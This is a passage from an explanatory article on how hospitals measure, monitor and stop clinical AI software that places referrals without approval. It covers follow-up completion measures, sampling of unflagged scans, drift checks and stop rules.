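Once an action runs without approval, the main measure should be whether patients got the care they needed. ACR's principal measure is a good model. It counts the patients who had the recommended imaging between 30 days before the due date and 60 days after it. Hospitals may exclude patients for documented reasons, such as palliative care or a patient's decision against the scan after a discussion.

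Under other ACR measures, radiologists should state the location of the finding, the type of scan and the time frame. Someone should also report the finding directly to the referring clinician within five business days and to the patient within 30, and enter it in a tracking system with a due date. In one study that ACR cites, completed follow-up rose from 43.1% to 70.5% after a practice introduced such a system.

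The communication and tracking measures can't replace the first measure, because a hospital could score perfectly on them even if no patient had a scan. The ACR announced in *Early Adopters Wanted* (2022) that the measures had proved valid and feasible in testing, and invited practices to adopt them.

The ACR designed the measures for masses and lesions on scans, so they don't cover Samuel's ECG and fit Ruth's calcium poorly. They also don't count unnecessary follow-up, so a hospital that referred everyone would score well on completion. Hospitals therefore also need to record how many automatic referrals the specialist considered inappropriate.

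Completion rates also depend on how long patients are followed. In one eye-screening programme that Leigh and colleagues describe, 32.6% of referred patients had attended after three months and 55.4% after a year. Two hospitals with identical care could report very different rates if they stopped counting at different times.

Missed cases are harder to find because no alert leads to them, so the hospital has to review some patients the software did not flag. If 1 in 500 unflagged scans contains a missed lung clot, a random sample of 500 would include no missed clots more than a third of the time. Adding scans that scored just below the cut-off would find more, but staff would need to analyse them separately from the random sample. For an AI-ECG, the hospital can look at echocardiograms that unflagged patients had for other reasons, although these patients tend to be sicker than the rest.

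Performance can also shift after a change that seems unrelated to the AI, such as a new scanner. Tracking each scanner's weekly number of alerts per 100 scans would reveal a sudden jump. But that rate can stay the same while the model flags the wrong patients, so staff still have to check a sample of its readings for accuracy.

After a software update, the hospital can run the new version on a fixed set of old cases and examine every result that changed. Testing the software with a new scanner requires new scans from that scanner. If the vendor replaces the language model inside an agent, or the hospital changes the EHR's list of referral destinations, the affected actions should go back to full approval until the new version has its own track record.

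### Stopping the software

Someone needs the authority to switch an action off without calling a meeting. The governance frameworks that Aránguiz Dias and colleagues discuss support this in general terms. The National Academy of Medicine's AI Code of Conduct emphasizes dividing responsibilities clearly throughout a system's life, and the American Medical Association's principles call for formal accountability at executive level. The researchers object that these frameworks are written as if people agree on what they are governing, but their interviewees disagreed about what "agentic" means. A hospital can avoid this disagreement by listing every action the software may take, whether it needs approval, and who can stop it.

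It also helps to agree beforehand on what will stop the automatic action, because people who have invested in a system tend to explain away its first failures. An order for the wrong patient should stop it at once. For less serious errors, the hospital can set a monthly limit. Suppose it reviews 100 automatic referrals a month and normally finds two inappropriate ones. A rule to stop at six would cause a false alarm about once every five years. If the true rate rose to 8%, the rule would stop the referrals in the first month about four times out of five.

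Switching off the AI may not cancel orders already waiting in the echocardiography lab's queue or messages scheduled for the next morning. Staff should practise stopping the system and then check that nothing more reaches a patient.

They also have to take over the work, which nobody did when a step was switched off in the Philips service. UTMB's staff could easily phone their few high-risk calcium patients, but Northwestern's system flagged more than 2,000 reports a month, and no hospital keeps enough spare staff to handle that many by hand. Northwestern's fallback would have to start with the most urgent patients, and the software has to save a list of them somewhere staff can open it when the software is down.
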